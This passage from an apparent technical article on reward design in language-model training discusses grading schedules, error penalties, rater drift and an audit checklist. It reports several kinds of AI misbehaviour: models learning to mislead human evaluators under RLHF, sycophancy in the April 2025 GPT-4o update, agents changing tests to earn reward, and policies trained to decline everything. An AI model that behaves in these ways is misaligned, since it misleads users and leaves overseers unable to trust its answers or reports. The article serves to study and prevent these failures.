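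This is good evidence that the order of rewards can matter, although the second set of runs had 200 more training steps. The gap between the rewards for correct work and for bluffing changed, but the checking program never accepted a wrong answer, so the generous phase wasn't lenient in the usual sense.

That distinction mattered on an easier version of the task, with one run for each condition. After a generous phase with real checking, the model stayed at least 89% honest when the researchers cut the reward. When the generous phase instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, the success rate didn't improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. The experiment therefore supports rewarding correct work generously early in training, but not accepting incorrect work.

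The reward for honesty can also be too large. In a version with computer programs, the honest answer to a faulty program was to call it buggy and give an input that made it fail. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for this until an attempt earned three times as much as a bluff, two models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy too.

*DHRCL* (2026) tested when to change the reward while training models to write code. The reward combined passing tests with credit for valid syntax, successful execution and a program structure similar to the reference solution. Changing stages in response to the learning trend gave better results than a fixed combination of rewards or a schedule set in advance.

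A related method makes the tasks harder without changing the grading. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the model gets conversations with more turns once its average reward passes a threshold. A model trained on mixed lengths from the start also did well, but its training was less stable.

### Tightening too early or too late

If a developer raises the pass mark so far that the pass rate falls from 60% to 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain only failures. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that introducing hard criteria too early can remove most of a schedule's benefit. When they required only 10 good steps in a row before introducing them, the average score was 57.81%, barely above the 57.56% for equal weights. Requiring 20 steps gave 60.06%, and 30 gave 59.67%. They think 10 steps were too few to distinguish real progress from a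 brief improvement, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

If the developer waits too long to raise the standard, the policy may stop producing the better answers that a stricter standard would reward. Suppose mediocre and good answers both get full marks, and training happens to make 99% of answers mediocre. If the developer then rewards only good answers, the gradient towards them will be about 25 times smaller than if the two kinds were still equally common.

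A developer can test a new pass mark before using it by applying it to the latest batch of answers. If between 20% and 80% would pass, and the pass rate is similar across prompts, at most about 17% of groups of eight answers would have identical scores. The developer should also check the pass rate for individual prompts, because an average of 50% could come from some prompts that the policy always gets right and others that it always gets wrong.

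### Two standards in one reward model

Raising the standard for human raters creates a further problem if the developer keeps their old scores, because a reward model trained on both old and new scores can rank answers in an order that no rater intended. For example, raters might give a good answer one point more than a mediocre one in both week one and week ten, but score everything two points lower in week ten. A mediocre answer from week one then scores one point higher than a good answer from week ten. The policy has also improved by week ten, so most of the answers scored under the stricter standard are good, and the reward model can learn to associate good answers with lower scores.

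| | Mediocre answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Week one | 90 answers, each scored 4 | 10 answers, each scored 5 |
| Week ten | 10 answers, each scored 2 | 90 answers, each scored 3 |
| Average of all scores | 3.8 | 3.2 |

A reward model that minimises squared error will learn the average score for each kind of answer. It will score mediocre answers higher than good ones, because most of the mediocre answers came from the lenient week. Reinforcement learning would then undo the improvement that led the developer to raise the standard.

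The simplest remedy is to have raters score the old answers again under the new standard. If that costs too much, they can rescore a sample of a few hundred, and the developer can use the two sets of scores to work out how to convert the rest. In the example, subtracting 2 from the week-one scores would be enough. Subtracting a fixed number won't work if the developer has, for instance, stopped giving credit for code that runs but fails its tests, because the right correction then depends on the answer.

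Comparisons within each week avoid the problem in the table, but they don't help if the new standard reverses some preferences. Suppose 60 early comparisons favour a long answer and 40 later ones favour a short one. A Bradley–Terry model will score the long answer higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4, even though the current standard favours the short one. The developer then has to remove or replace the old comparisons.

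Developers who expect to change the standard should have raters record facts about an answer separately from its overall score. If raters recorded that a program ran but failed two tests, a new formula can turn those facts into a stricter score without new ratings. Shao et al. and Rezaei et al. instead avoid mixing standards by having a language model score new answers with the current rubric at each step, so no separate reward model has to learn from scores given under an earlier rubric.

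### Reasons to keep the standard fixed

A fixed standard is easier to teach to raters, and its scores mean the same thing in week ten as in week one. If it has more than two levels, it may also make a schedule for raising the standard unnecessary. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared fixed rewards for an agent that works over several turns. Pass-or-fail rewards lowered its average score from 0.522 to 0.484, while graded rewards raised it to 0.563, or 0.560 with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1). Most of the benefit came from distinguishing between failures, which even a coarse fixed scale can do.

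Sometimes a strict standard works from the beginning. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a system to choose the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only exactly correct selections improved this ability by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 for partial credit. Partial credit also made the full system, which goes on to write the database query, 1.5 points worse than before training. The suggested explanation is that partial credit taught the model to make reasonable but incomplete selections, a risk identified in Ng and colleagues' theorem.

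Whether a strict start works also depends on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models had to put the parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit for one model, but much worse for another. The paper suggests that the second model earned rewards too rarely to train stably. A developer can check for this by sampling a few groups of answers from the starting model. If most groups contain both passes and failures under the strict standard, the model can already learn from it, and there's little reason to start with an easier one.

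## What grading rules and schedules teach, and how to spot trouble

Pass-or-fail scoring encourages the policy to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Students answer every question for the same reason when an exam doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and an error costs $c$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - c(1 - p)$ from answering, which is more than 0 when

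$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

| Cost of an error | Answering pays above | Expected score for an answer at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain why language models confidently state plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Of ten well-known benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, which uses a ten-point scale, declining might still score lower than a fair answer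 containing false claims.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but its error rate is 56 points higher. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer (4.6/56) puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

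When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower before because it had withheld guesses, a few of which would have been right.

The *Nature* paper proposes stating the scoring rule in every question. The rule can penalize errors or reward declining to answer, because scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −3 for an error create the same incentives as 1, 0.75 and 0. Adding 3 to each score in the first set and dividing by 4 gives the second, so GRPO would also treat the two sets identically.

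The researchers tested the proposal by giving four models a simple check against false answers. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table shows average scores in pairs, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
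| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would accept it if the scoring penalized errors, whether or not the question stated that rule. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, since it alone raised GPT-5's score before the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

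The models still guessed too much. With error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The stated penalty for an error ranged from 1 to 100, and the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time at every level. The models in the *Nature* study did decline more often as the penalty rose. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model may be better at detecting that it can't recall a name than that it has made a mistake in a long calculation. Both studies found that stating a penalty isn't enough to make a model cautious when it should be. These models are no longer the newest, so the size of the problem may have changed.

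### Training with a penalty for errors

A developer can instead put the penalty in the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards using GRPO. One gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for an error. The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that couldn't look anything up.

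| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Right, declined or wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training on right-or-not rewards raised accuracy but also made errors more common, as the formula predicts. Adding the middle score reduced errors by 43 points and correct answers by about 6 points. For a Qwen model of similar size, errors fell by 58 points and correct answers by 10.

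Mohamadi and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything.

On competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 cut errors from 11.4% to 6.25%, while the share of correct answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for declining controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

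No single training penalty was best for every purpose. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the puzzle models without deducting anything for errors, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84. When they deducted 20 for each error, that model scored −2.36 and the one trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56. The developer therefore has to decide how much an error harms the user before choosing the reward.

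#### How a policy can learn to decline everything

Under GRPO, the share of a group's attempted answers that are correct replaces the policy's confidence. A refusal scores 0, so it beats the group's average whenever $c$ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. With a penalty of $c = 3$ for each wrong answer, a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two refusals has an average of −2/8, so training reinforces the refusals. The policy was right in four of its six attempts, or 67%, which is below the 75% threshold.

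If no answer in the group is correct, refusals always score highest. With six wrong answers and two refusals, each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 for any error penalty above 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Choosing a milder penalty therefore doesn't weaken the push toward refusing in these groups.

This is a problem early in training. Suppose a policy gets a question right 5% of the time and could learn to do better. Even if it always tried, 66% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Training would reinforce any refusal in such a group, so the policy would try less often and have fewer successes to learn from. Once it refuses every time, the scores are identical and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports that it can prevent accuracy from improving or even reduce it.

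Wei and colleagues used the same three scores and saw a better pattern. During training, refusals became less common in groups with at least one correct answer and more common in groups with none. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the starting model answers correctly. A policy can also recover from too much caution. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' models, trained with a penalty of 10, declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. A developer who sees refusals rise should check whether they are rising on questions the starting model could answer.

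#### Can a model know when to decline?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation based on incentives. It argues that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so a model trained to decline only learns another pattern of words and cannot detect when that pattern applies.

The training results are evidence against the strong form of this claim. Mohamadi and colleagues' models declined hard puzzles far more often than easy ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained to avoid claims that conflict with retrieved documents declined 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right. Some internal signal must guide these refusals, though it may fail on questions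 unlike those in training.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds to the general claim of inevitability by arguing that models can always decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination. By that definition, even "I don't know" can be a hallucination, though for a user it is very different from an invented date.

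### Does occasional reward make behaviour last?

Animals that get food for only some of their correct responses tend to keep responding longer once the food stops than animals that got it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* reports it in many species and under many conditions, and *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that most tests have used animals. Animals rewarded only some of the time also learn the behaviour more slowly, according to *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*.

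The effect might seem to be a reason for raters to withhold some praise. But a simple error-correcting learner shows the reverse. Suppose it stores a value $V$ for an action and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V).$$

The value settles at 1 if the action earns 1 every time, and hovers around 0.5 if it earns 1 on half the trials. Once rewards stop, each trial multiplies the value by 0.9. It takes 22 trials to fall from 1 to 0.1, but only 16 to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so occasional reward makes the behaviour fade sooner.

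#### Why animals differ from the simple learner

In an account set out in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, an animal may be working out whether the rules have changed, and occasional reward makes the end of reward harder to notice. A single miss is a clear sign of change if food has followed every response, but if food has followed half of them at random, seven misses in a row still happen by chance almost 1% of the time.

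Another account, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* attributes to Gallistel and Gibbon, and to Nevin, is that an animal gives up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If that number is ten, the animal will respond ten times if food used to follow every response, and twenty times if it followed every second one. On this account, the animal rewarded less often seems more persistent only because the experimenter counts responses instead of missed rewards.

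Memory of the previous trial could also explain the effect. As *Avian Emotions* describes, an animal on occasional reward has often responded just after a trial with no food, so the start of extinction feels familiar. An animal that always got food has not had that experience. This explanation works best when trials are seconds or minutes apart. Birds also show the effect when trials are far apart, so a short-lived memory can't be the whole explanation.

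Frustration may have a longer-lasting effect. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of this research, describes how a missing reward can make the response that usually follows it more vigorous. On this account, an animal that is rewarded only occasionally learns to keep responding while it expects frustration, and it continues to do so when the food stops for good.

According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, behavioural momentum theory separates how fast an animal responds from how well the behaviour survives a change. The rate depends on whether responding produces the reward, while persistence depends on the total reward the animal gets in that setting, including any it gets without responding. Free food should therefore make a pigeon peck less often but keep pecking longer when conditions change.

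Momentum theory alone predicts the wrong result here, because an animal that gets food for every response receives more food and should persist longer once the food stops. The theory must also account for something else, such as the end of constant reward being a bigger and more obvious change. Measuring persistence by missing rewards instead of responses also removes much of the conflict.

#### What to expect from a policy

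In most of these accounts, the learner responds to its recent history of reward, which the simple learner ignores. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes work by Redish and colleagues, who gave a reinforcement learning program information about the time since its last reward. The program then showed the effect. Chatbot training usually changes the policy's weights after each batch without giving the policy a record of the rewards it received.

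If every answer in a group scores 0, GRPO makes no change, so withdrawing all reward doesn't weaken a behaviour, whatever the earlier schedule. The behaviour declines only when something else scores higher. In the simplest policy, with two possible answers, an answer that scores 1 only half the time gets half the average update of one that always scores 1. If the developer later rewards only the other answer, the policy takes as long to return to even odds as it would have taken to learn the first answer at full reward. After equal training, an answer that was always rewarded therefore takes twice as long to reverse as one that was rewarded half the time.

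A brief search found no published test of the effect on a modern language model, so this prediction rests on the arithmetic. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a recurrent network that quickly lost an association when the reward stopped, and later relearned it faster than it had first learned it. Faster relearning doesn't show that occasional reward would make behaviour last. Until someone tests this, raters have no good reason to withhold credit from answers that deserve it, and doing so makes training slower and noisier.

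### What easily pleased raters teach

Generous raters do little harm unless they are generous only to certain answers, which changes what the policy learns.

One kind of selective generosity is missing errors. Suppose raters notice a share $d$ of errors and give full marks to the rest. The average cost of an error is then $dc - (1 - d)$ instead of $c$, and answering pays above a confidence of

$$1 - \frac{1}{d(1 + c)}$$

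as long as this is above zero. The table shows the result for an intended error cost of 3.

| Errors that raters notice | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% or fewer | 0% |

Raters who miss three quarters of the errors therefore teach the policy to guess every time, even though their guidelines penalise errors heavily. The policy can increase its reward by being right more often or by making its errors harder to notice.

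*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied the second possibility in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, so approval can rise without better answers. The models are old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Those models were right more often, yet human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, their explanations weren't convincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

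Raters can also favour answers that please them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which people preferred responses that agreed with them. A policy trained on such preferences can become sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It started restoring the previous version the next day.

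OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of past chats may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

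A small change in weights can cause this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has $1 - w$, the flattering answer scores higher overall when $2w > 1 - w$, or when $w$ is more than a third. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore switch the policy from learning honesty to learning flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

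The reviews before release didn't stop the update. The new model generally did well on the standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so a model trained on those ratings was likely to do well in it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave the users' positive signals more weight than the testers' doubts. It later said that choice was wrong.

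More detailed grading hasn't removed the problem, as the unearned credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' 2026 rubric experiments showed.

### An audit during training

A developer can check for these problems early enough to fix them. The checks below start with the raters because every later comparison with human scores depends on them.

#### 1. Have old outputs rated again

Suppose answers averaged 3.6 in week one and average 3.3 in week ten. The model may have gotten worse, or the raters may have become stricter. To tell which, the developer can mix 200 answers from each week, remove dates and model names, and have the same raters grade them all in random order. Both sets should answer the same prompts, because harder prompts in week ten would make the model look worse.

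| Week-one answers, rated again | What happened to the raters | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | No change | Worse by 0.3 |
| 3.3 | Stricter by 0.3 | No change |
| 3.0 | Stricter by 0.6 | Better by 0.3 |
| 4.0 | More lenient by 0.4 | Worse by 0.7 |

If scores typically vary by about a point, differences below 0.2 could be due to chance. Old answers may also look worse next to better ones, so another group should rate some of the old answers without seeing the better ones.

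#### 2. Compare the reward model with fresh human scores

A blind comparison of current answers with earlier ones, like the one made between rounds of data collection, can also show how much of a rise in the reward model's scores is real. The developer checks the raters' choices against the probabilities the reward model gives.

Suppose the reward model scores the new answer about 2 points higher in each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should prefer it 88% of the time. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the real lead is closer to 0.2 points, and most of the gain in score doesn't reflect what raters prefer. If they prefer it less than half the time, the developer should stop training and update the reward model.

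Raters and the reward model can agree and still be wrong in the same way, so an expert with more time and access to sources should check some of the pairs. If the expert disagrees with the raters, a better reward model would only reproduce their mistakes more accurately. The raters need more time, better tools or more relevant knowledge instead.

#### 3. Read the highest-scoring outputs

When a reward model overvalues a trick, the answers that use it collect at the top of the model's ranking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers use such a trick. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them, while the 50 highest-scoring answers may all use it.

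The reader should look for features that these answers share and ordinary good answers lack. It is reassuring if these answers have little in common apart from being good. A repeated phrase or an odd layout suggests that the reward model has learned a false sign of quality. Answers that are persuasive but wrong suggest that raters have been missing errors. In agents' work, the reader should also check whether the agent earned points in ways that don't advance the task, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program.

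#### 4. Track length, flattery and refusals

Length needs its own check because people and automatic judges can mistake detail for quality. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. If the new policy wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between answers of similar length, the gain probably comes from length. The extra text may still help users, so someone should read it before the developer penalises length.

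To check for flattery, the developer can ask the same factual questions twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong belief. Suppose the model starts training with 90% of its answers right on the plain version and 80% on the other. If that 10-point gap grows to 25 during training, the feedback is teaching the model to agree with users, whereas a gap that stays at 10 means the model already had the habit.

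Flattery in a model's answers can come from the raters or the reward model. To find out which, the developer can add a compliment to some answers without changing anything else. If the reward model scores the flattering versions 0.5 higher, it predicts that raters will prefer them 62% of the time. If new raters do prefer them about that often, the rating guidelines need to change. If they choose each version equally often, the reward model has learned something the raters didn't intend, and training it on comparisons like these can correct it.

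Evaluations should report accuracy, wrong answers and refusals separately. If accuracy stays at 30% while errors rise from 40% to 70%, the policy has started guessing on questions it used to decline. If refusals rise and errors hardly fall, it is declining questions it could have answered correctly.

#### 5. Test on tasks that nobody has graded

Finally, the developer needs some tasks that were not used in the feedback and a reliable way to mark them. These could be programming tasks with hidden tests, or questions that experts mark without seeing the training rubric. Marking them with the same reward model would not provide an independent check.

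If scores rise on both the graded and the ungraded tasks, the policy has probably improved in general. If they rise only on the graded tasks, it has learned something narrow, which may be a useful skill or a trick. If they fall on the ungraded tasks, training may have rewarded a trick that does harm elsewhere, or the policy may have forgotten something. You can tell these two apart by reading the failed responses. A policy that has forgotten something tends to make ordinary mistakes, while a trick tends to appear where it doesn't belong, such as a long list of health warnings in reply to a simple question.

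A task stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model, even if it is never part of the reward. Some tasks should therefore stay unused until the final decision.

Developers also have to be prepared to block a release over bad results. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over concerns like those its testers had raised, even when trials with users look good. A developer can make that decision easier by writing down limits before training starts, for example that it won't release the model if accuracy drops by more than 15 points when users express wrong beliefs.
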